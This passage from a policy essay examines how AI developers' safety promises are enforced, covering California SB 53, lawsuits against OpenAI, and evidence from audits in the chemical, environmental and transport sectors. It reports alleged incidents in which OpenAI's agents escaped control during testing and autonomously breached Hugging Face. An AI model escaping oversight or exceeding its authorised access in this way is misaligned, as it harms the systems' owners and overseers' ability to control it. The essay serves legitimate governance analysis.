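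Those paragraphs don't mention SB 53 or the Preparedness Framework, and neither claim is brought directly under SB 53. SB 53 could still matter, because a plaintiff can use a breach of another law to show that a business practice was "unlawful". But Bonta had practical reasons to prefer the older laws. SB 53 covers only catastrophic risks, and its definition of a reportable loss of control requires death or bodily injury, which the Hugging Face attack is not known to have caused. SB 53 also provides only for fines when a developer breaks its framework. Under the older laws, Bonta can ask a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

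The state is also seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. OpenAI has told the state that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalty would be 80 × 2 × $2,500, or $400,000. A court might instead count misleading statements, which could produce a far larger sum. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of some 240,000 violations.

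Outside findings are secondary in the complaint's opening. Bonta writes that OpenAI "and third parties" have identified attacks similar to the one on Hugging Face. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the figure of 80 is higher than both the number OpenAI had disclosed and the number outside researchers had found. The most damaging evidence therefore came from the company itself. Bonta accuses OpenAI of ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped, which is a different charge from ignoring an assessor's advice. A win for California would make false safety assurances riskier, but it wouldn't necessarily oblige a developer to act on an audit.

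Bonta also accuses OpenAI of thwarting his investigation. He says it answered his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages. If a state with subpoena powers struggles to learn what happened inside a developer, an assessor who needs the company's permission for access will probably not do better. The court case may reveal more, since judges can order companies to hand over documents.

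OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has found. He cited the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and its stronger safeguards, and said the company would keep working constructively with the attorney general. No court has ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law or created a public nuisance.

Private groups can't sue under SB 53's penalty clause, so they have relied on other laws. In September a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI under California's anti-hacking law over its agents' breach of Hugging Face. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the suit also cites a new state law that stops defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously. The group says the breach harmed it by forcing it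 to divert resources to educating the public and regulators, according to ABC News' *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. A court may find this harm too indirect. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reported that four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen and Irreplaceable Education Fund, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX on November 12 to halt further development. The plaintiffs quote the companies' own warnings about catastrophe at length in their complaint. Companies' lawyers may conclude that frank statements about risk are dangerous, which would be bad for anyone who wants developers to publish adverse findings.

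### Which laws require an audit?

The table compares SB 53 with other measures. The entries for SB 813 and AB 1405 describe the 2025 versions of those California bills.

| Measure | Does it require an outside audit? | Must the developer publish the result? | Must the developer act on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No | It must summarise its risk assessments and the extent of outsiders' involvement | Only if its own framework requires it |
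| New York's RAISE Act | No | Much as in California | Only if its own framework requires it |
| Illinois SB 315 | Apparently, every year for large developers | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| California SB 813 | No, it would offer voluntary certification | No general duty; certifiers would report to the state | Only as far as necessary to keep its certificate |
| California AB 1405 | No, it would regulate AI auditors | No | No |
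| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The Code normally requires outside evaluation of the riskiest models | Sometimes, in summary | It must reduce the risk to an acceptable level, but need not follow the evaluator's advice |

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its final version closely follows SB 53, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois appears to go further by requiring an independent audit, but the details need checking against the final text. An audit limited to whether the developer followed its own framework would have the same weakness as Anthropic's procedural review.

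Under SB 813, private bodies approved by the state would certify AI models. In the bill's original version, a certified developer would gain some protection against lawsuits over harm its model caused. A developer could lose its certificate after an adverse finding, so it would have a reason to comply even if it had promised nothing. However, certifiers might compete for customers by being lenient. AB 1405 provides for a public register of auditors and a way to report their misconduct, but it does not require companies to hire an auditor.

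The EU relies least on what a developer has chosen to promise. Its AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" once training has used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must evaluate such a model and reduce its risks. The Code of Practice is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories must let independent outsiders evaluate these models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or the signatory can't find a qualified evaluator. They must also not go ahead with a model whose systemic risks are unacceptable.

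Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, order a developer to reduce a risk and withdraw a model from the market. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $30 billion in revenue, 3% is $900 million, or 900 times California's maximum for one violation. An adverse finding could have serious consequences in Europe if the Commission learned of it and agreed with it. It is too early to tell how readily the Commission will use these powers.

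In August 2025, OpenAI asked California to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU code or a safety agreement with a federal agency (OpenAI, 2025). SB 53 contains only a narrow version of this idea. The state may let developers report critical incidents under an equivalent federal standard, but they still have to publish and follow a framework.

The White House Accord of September 2026 is nonbinding, NPR reports, so no agency can fine a signatory for failing to hire the outside auditor or evaluator it promised. Consumer law might give the promise some force if a company falsely advertised that it had complied. A company that hired an auditor but ignored the findings would apparently still have kept the promise.

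### New York City's hiring audits

New York City has tried requiring companies to publish audit results without requiring them to correct anything. Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers employers that rely heavily on automated software to choose candidates. An independent auditor must have checked the software for bias within the past year, and the employer must post a summary of the results and tell candidates about the software.

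For each group, the summary gives the share of people the software selects, divided by the share for the group with the highest selection rate. If the software selects 40% of men and 28% of women, the ratio for women is 28/40, or 0.7. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning of possible discrimination. But an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.7 has complied with the city's law and may keep using the software, unless it is breaking an ordinary discrimination law.

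For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 (under 5%) and notices to candidates from 13. Employers without them didn't necessarily break the law. Some didn't use the software it covers, and others could decide that theirs didn't influence hiring enough to count. Outsiders couldn't tell these employers from the ones that were ignoring the law.

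The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement in December 2025. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential cases. The city had relied mostly on complaints and received only two in about two years. Rejected applicants rarely know that software was involved, so they have little reason to complain. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation.

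These counts show that companies may not publish at all if they decide for themselves whether a duty to publish applies and officials don't check. So few employers published anything that the counts are little evidence of whether employers fixed biased software. SB 53 also leaves important judgements to the company, but California has only a few large developers to watch. Bonta's office announced plans in 2025 to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). The office could at least read every framework and compare it with what the developer does.

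### Do enforceable promises become weaker?

A developer that can be fined for breaking a promise has a reason to promise less. Suppose that, with no threat of fines, it would promise ten safety measures and carry out seven. If the state fined it for each one it missed, it might promise and carry out only five. Its compliance rate would rise from 70% to 100%, but the public would get two fewer measures.

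SB 53 encourages this response because the developer writes most of the standard that the attorney general can sue to enforce. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, complained about "how low the floor SB 53 sets", since a company only has to adopt a plan of its choice, communicate honestly about it and follow it.

Developers can also keep their stronger promises out of the document the law requires. In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53 and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy that could go beyond the law. SB 53 defines a framework broadly enough that a court might decide the scaling policy counts as one too. If the court decides otherwise, the state could fine Anthropic for breaking the compliance framework, but it would have to use the rules on misleading statements to penalize breaches of the scaling policy.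 Keeping the documents separate lets a developer make ambitious promises with less legal risk, so the law needn't make it abandon them.

There is little evidence yet that SB 53 has led companies to weaken their promises. Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. OpenAI began rewriting its framework later that year. Both companies gave other reasons for the changes. Lawyers may have influenced both decisions, but nobody has shown that they did.

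A statute can avoid much of the problem by setting a minimum. If the law in the example required seven measures and officials enforced it, the developer couldn't reduce its promises to five. SB 53 sets a minimum list of topics but leaves the content to the developer. The EU requires developers to reduce serious risks whatever their frameworks promise. That duty is much harder to evade through careful drafting, but officials must judge whether a company has done enough.

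A legislature that didn't trust regulators to make that judgement could start by requiring developers to answer each adverse finding in writing and send the answer to a regulator. A developer couldn't escape this requirement by removing a sentence from its framework. It could still reject the assessor's advice, but it would have to give its reasons, and the law on misleading statements could apply if those reasons were false. Any improvement that followed would be due to the statute, and a voluntary promise would matter only where it required more than the statute did.

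## What do audits in other industries show?

The effect of a voluntary promise is easier to detect in an industry with hundreds of companies than in one with a dozen. In 1990 some American chemical companies joined a safety programme and others didn't. Larger plants in both groups had to report their pollution to the government, so researchers could compare the groups over several years. Some studies measured the effect of a promise on pollution, and one measured the effect of honest audits on companies that had promised nothing. No study of this kind measured whether a promise makes a company act on an adverse finding, which is what matters for AI developers.

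### A promise that nobody checked

The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. During that decade, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and polls showed that the public blamed the whole industry. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade body, responded in October 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care, which required every member to adopt ten principles and over 100 management practices.

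The programme had a lot in common with AI safety frameworks. Companies set their own targets (King and Lenox, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, 2000). One code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but didn't specify how much, so a company could in principle have met it with a trivial reduction. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and its chief executive signed the result, but no outsider had to check it. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the programme, but it had never done so.

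King and Lenox studied 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They added up each facility's reported emissions of 246 chemicals, weighted by toxicity. They then compared this total with their estimate of what a facility of the same size in the same branch of the industry would normally emit. They counted a company as improving if its facilities became cleaner relative to similar ones.

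Members improved 0.045 points a year more slowly than non-members, on a scale where companies typically differed by about 0.8 points. When King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time, membership was still associated with slower improvement, but the association was no longer statistically significant. That test depended on the few companies that joined or left after 1990, so it had little statistical power. King and Lenox were cautious about claiming that the programme did harm, but more confident that it didn't help.

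King and Lenox also compared how each group's toxic emissions changed after 1990, which comes closer to showing what members would have done without the promise. Before 1990, members and non-members were reducing their emissions at similar rates. Afterwards, yearly reductions grew by about 11 percentage points among non-members but only about 2 points among members. King and Lenox suggest that activists and the public may have turned their attention to the companies that hadn't joined. Membership would then have worked as a "smoke screen" that made good and bad companies look alike.

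The whole industry's toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, so the association could probably have reported impressive progress by its members without comparing them with non-members. AI developers' reports of their own improvements have the same weakness.

The chemical companies that joined also polluted more than similar companies that didn't. Companies with more to hide, or more to learn, were more likely to sign up. Part of the difference may exist only because members reported their emissions more accurately. With AI developers, the worry was the opposite, that careful companies make more promises and so make promises look effective. A comparison of AI developers with and without frameworks could therefore be biased in either direction.

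Responsible Care resembles the joint promises AI companies made at the White House and in Seoul more than it resembles a policy that one developer wrote for itself. A chemical company had to accept the programme to stay in its trade association, whether or not its managers believed in it, whereas the people at Anthropic presumably believed in their policy when they wrote it.

### A standard with outside auditors

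ISO 14001 is an international standard for environmental management, launched in 1996. To be certified, a facility must review its environmental practices, draw up a plan, decide who is responsible for what and have a way of correcting problems. It doesn't have to show that it pollutes less, but an outside auditor normally checks the system before certification and every year afterward. By one estimate, setting up and auditing the system cost from $25,000 to over $100,000 per facility.

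Potoski and Prakash, in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), examined 3,709 American facilities subject to clean air law and measured how much of 2000 and 2001 each had spent in violation. By the end of 2001, 151 of the facilities had certificates. Certified facilities were in violation 11.4% of the time and the others 12.5%, a difference of about four days a year. After a statistical correction, Potoski and Prakash estimated that certification reduced a facility's time in violation by about 25 days a year.

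Most of the estimated benefit therefore comes from the correction. A correction was reasonable because facilities with middling records were the most likely to seek a certificate, so the raw figures may compare them with facilities that had less room to improve. Potoski and Prakash first estimated each facility's chance of joining, based on its size, past violations, inspections and other factors, and then adjusted the comparison accordingly. The method assumes that a facility's emissions affected its decision to join but did not otherwise affect whether it broke the law. They report that the result holds without this assumption, but it then depends on an assumption about the statistical distribution of the factors they couldn't observe. The estimate of 25 days is plausible, but much less certain than a result from a randomised experiment.

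Managers and regulators repeatedly told Potoski and Prakash that the outside audit discouraged companies from shirking on purpose. The two researchers think the management system helps with a different problem, that companies often break rules they don't know about or have lost track of. If so, some of the benefit doesn't depend on reputation. An AI developer that keeps a list of its commitments and assigns each one to a named employee would probably miss fewer of them, even if no outsider ever checked.

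### Why the two results differ

One possible explanation is that ISO 14001 had outside auditors and Responsible Care did not. King and Lenox argued that "informed outsiders" might have to impose sanctions for self-regulation to work. The chemical industry later moved partway towards this. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that when Lenox presented further research that year, Responsible Care's vice president replied that it had replaced its old codes and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification. From 2005, every member had to have a certificate from an outside auditor. King later wrote, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that a federal report had credited his and Lenox's research with directly helping the programme achieve its promise.

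The industry may therefore have changed its rules partly because of an adverse independent finding, but it is less clear that the new rules reduced pollution. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and compared members with non-members before and after certification became compulsory. It found no statistically discernible effect on average. A real effect could have been too small or too uneven to detect, but this study is the most direct test of whether the new rules reduced pollution, and it doesn't support the claim that they did.

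The two studies may also disagree partly because they measured different things, but this can't be the whole explanation. A company can obey the law more often without polluting less, because American clean air rules mostly govern equipment and record-keeping. But *Covenants with weak swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) examined over 3,000 facilities and found that the certified ones also reduced their emissions more than the others.

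The way companies joined may matter more. Each ISO 14001 facility, or its parent company, chose to pay for certification, while Responsible Care members had to accept it or leave their trade association. A manager who has asked for an audit is more likely to want to know what it finds, so the same auditor could have more effect on a willing company than on a reluctant one. If this is right, the ISO 14001 result shows the effect of certification on companies that want it, and it would be a mistake to expect as much from a developer that hires an assessor only because its rivals have.

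National law may also explain some of the difference. Potoski and Prakash (2014), in *Global Private Regimes, Domestic Public Law*, found that the effect of ISO 14001 depends on how strict a country's environmental rules are. The same voluntary standard may therefore work in one country and fail in another.

### Surveillance and threats

Regulators influence whether companies keep voluntary promises, even promises the regulators can't enforce. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) covers American industrial facilities from 1993 to 2003 and examines which of those that had committed to police themselves followed through. The facilities made this commitment under a programme in which the Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own violations.

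Facilities were more likely to keep their commitment if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to keep it if they had made it without an explicit threat of sanctions. Companies mind surveillance mainly because it can lead to penalties, so expecting further inspections gives them a continuing reason to do what they said. But if a company signs up to escape a particular penalty, it has got what it wanted once it signs. Short and Toffel also think that heavy-handed threats can undermine a company's own sense that it ought to obey the rules.

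In other industries, as in AI, a company can more easily afford to keep an expensive promise if inspectors would catch a rival that skimped on safety.

Facilities with poor records were significantly less likely to follow through on their commitments. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation is not a good way to reform struggling organisations and can't replace ordinary enforcement. For AI, this suggests that a promise from a developer that has just broken an earlier one deserves less trust than the same promise from a developer with a good record. The finding about threats is harder to apply to AI, because the political pressure behind the White House accord was much vaguer than a letter threatening one factory with a fine.

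After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. King and Lenox recount that the institute has twice passed its assessment of a plant to the government regulator, which then made its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown. A private body's adverse finding led to a much more severe response than any AI developer has yet faced, because it reached a regulator with legal powers. King and Lenox also note that nuclear operators were few and faced little competition. AI developers are few too, but they compete fiercely.

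### The Gujarat experiment

The studies so far share the weakness that companies chose whether to join. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan avoided it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, where the most polluting plants must have an outside audit every year. Normally a plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported bad news could expect to lose the client.

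For two years the researchers changed this arrangement for about half of 473 plants, which they selected at random. The other half went on as before. They changed several things together:

1. They assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant couldn't pick a lenient one.
2. They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, so a plant couldn't punish an auditor by withholding money.
3. They sent other technicians to repeat some of the measurements soon after the auditor's visit, so an auditor who invented a reading ran a real risk of discovery.
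4. In the second year, they also paid auditors more if their readings were accurate.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for soot and dust in their exhaust, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the reported readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new arrangement were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard.

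The plants then cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical difference between plants. The reductions were largest at the worst polluters, which the regulator was also most likely to punish. Because the researchers chose the plants at random, the new audit rules almost certainly caused the improvement. The experiment can't show how much each of the four changes contributed.

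None of these plants had made a voluntary promise, so the experiment doesn't test whether promises affect compliance. It does show that companies may act on audit findings when the findings are accurate and reach someone who can punish them. In terms of the earlier model of a developer's decision, the new rules raised the chance of exposure.

Later work in Gujarat suggests that the chance of exposure isn't enough by itself to make plants comply. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), by the same four economists, describes an experiment in which the regulator doubled its inspections of some plants and chose the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. The economists argued that the regulator's staff were already good at finding the extreme polluters, which it was willing to punish, and that random visits found fewer of them. Extra inspections will not change much if they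 mostly find modest violations that nobody intends to act on.

In Gujarat, plants chose and paid their own auditors. METR refuses payment from developers, but developers still decide whether to let it in. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms that stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor, and new payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine. They also propose an "auditor of auditors" for AI that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the American board that oversees accounting firms. This body would serve some of the same purpose as the repeat measurements, but reviewing an auditor's files is less likely to catch an invented result than having a technician repeat the test the following week.

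### Recommendations without legal force

The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes, train collisions and other transport accidents. It can recommend changes but can't order them or fine anyone. Since 1967 it has made more than 15,000 recommendations to regulators, companies and others. By its own account, recipients have taken acceptable action on more than 80% of them.

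The board asks the recipient of each recommendation for a reply, then publishes a status for the recommendation, such as "Open, Acceptable Response" or "Closed, Unacceptable Action". The Department of Transportation must by law reply within 90 days and give its reasons if it rejects the recommendation. Other recipients don't have to reply, but the board's public records will show if they don't.

A public list of recommendations and replies may work because it lets people connect an ignored recommendation with a later accident. An airline regulator that rejects a warning about a faulty part knows that, if the part fails, journalists and members of Congress can find the warning, its date and the reply within minutes. Without the list, they would first have to learn that the warning existed. The list also shows which recommendations have had no reply, so a recipient can't wait for everyone to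 forget them.

There is no comparison group, so nobody can say how many of the changes would have happened anyway. The board may also avoid recommendations that it expects recipients to reject. The board itself decides whether an action is acceptable, and can accept a substitute for what it originally asked for. The acceptance rate also depends on whether unfinished recommendations are counted. If recipients have carried out 64 of 100 recommendations, refused 16 and not finished 20, the rate is 80% of the settled cases but 64% of the total.

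Acceptance can also take decades. After a fatal collision in Connecticut in 1969, the board began to call for equipment that automatically stops a train before it hits another. Congress required such equipment on many lines in 2008, after a crash in California killed 25 people, and the railways finished installing it at the end of 2020. The board's public recommendations kept the idea under discussion over that half-century, but it took a law to get the expensive work done.

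OpenAI adopted 8 of METR's 17 recommendations on gpt-oss, or 47%. It had only weeks to respond, and METR was asking for changes to tests already under way, so this figure doesn't show that OpenAI is less responsive than a typical airline or railway. A fairer comparison would need a public list of every AI assessor's recommendations, with the status of each after one year and after two. An organisation without legal powers could keep this list if developers let assessors disclose at least the subject of each recommendation and whether the developer had dealt with it.

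### How far do these results apply to AI?

Outsiders can notice a broken promise more easily in AI than in chemicals, because the leading developers are few and well known. But they will find it harder to confirm that the promise was broken, because measurement standards are unsettled, models change quickly and few assessors are qualified to examine them.

The small number of AI developers should strengthen their promises, since a regulator can monitor all of them. A developer would also find it harder to conceal poor compliance in an industry average. But researchers won't be able to repeat the experiment by Duflo and her colleagues with six AI companies, because it needed hundreds of plants to detect an effect of 0.21 standard deviations.

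King and Lenox found that better-known chemical companies were more likely to join Responsible Care, but didn't improve significantly faster than obscure ones. They measured how well known a company was by asking business students which company names and brands they recognised. A famous company has more reputation to lose, but this may do more to encourage it to make a commitment than to keep one, unless the public can also see what the company does afterwards.

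Of the differences between AI audits and factory audits, the lack of settled measurements in AI weakens developers' promises the most. In Gujarat, a second technician could put a probe in the same chimney and compare the reading with a legal limit. If the second reading was far from the auditor's, the auditor had probably cheated or made a mistake. In AI, two honest assessors can disagree about whether a model is close to automating AI research, so a developer that dislikes such a finding can dispute the method instead of fixing the fault. This problem is smaller for simple facts, such as whether a monitor was switched on or a known security flaw is still open. Audits of those facts could work much as they do in factories.

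Fast product cycles can hinder or help compliance with adverse findings. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a developer changes its model or the software around it. They recommend that auditors state the assumptions behind each conclusion and treat it as expired once these no longer hold. Otherwise a developer can answer an adverse finding by saying that it concerned an old version. But a company that releases a new model every few months can often make a repair as part of work it had already planned, whereas a chemical company may have to rebuild part of a plant. The makers of face-analysis software made such repairs within seven months of the Gender Shades audit.

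AI developers can fix problems cheaply only if the fixes don't delay a model. An official at the Environmental Protection Agency told Potoski and Prakash that large facilities spent about $1 million on average to get an ISO 14001 certificate. A long delay to a leading model could cost a developer billions of dollars and let rivals overtake it. The effects found in factories are therefore a better guide to how developers will handle modest findings than to whether they would hold back a model.

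The shortage of assessors would make the Gujarat reform hard to copy. Random assignment works when there are many qualified auditors. If only two organisations can test a model for its ability to help with biological weapons, a developer has an even chance of getting the one it would have chosen. Repeating the tests is harder still, because the second organisation may be the first one's only competitor, or may have helped to design the test. But developers could start paying fees into a central pool while there are only a handful of assessors, and the money could help to train more.
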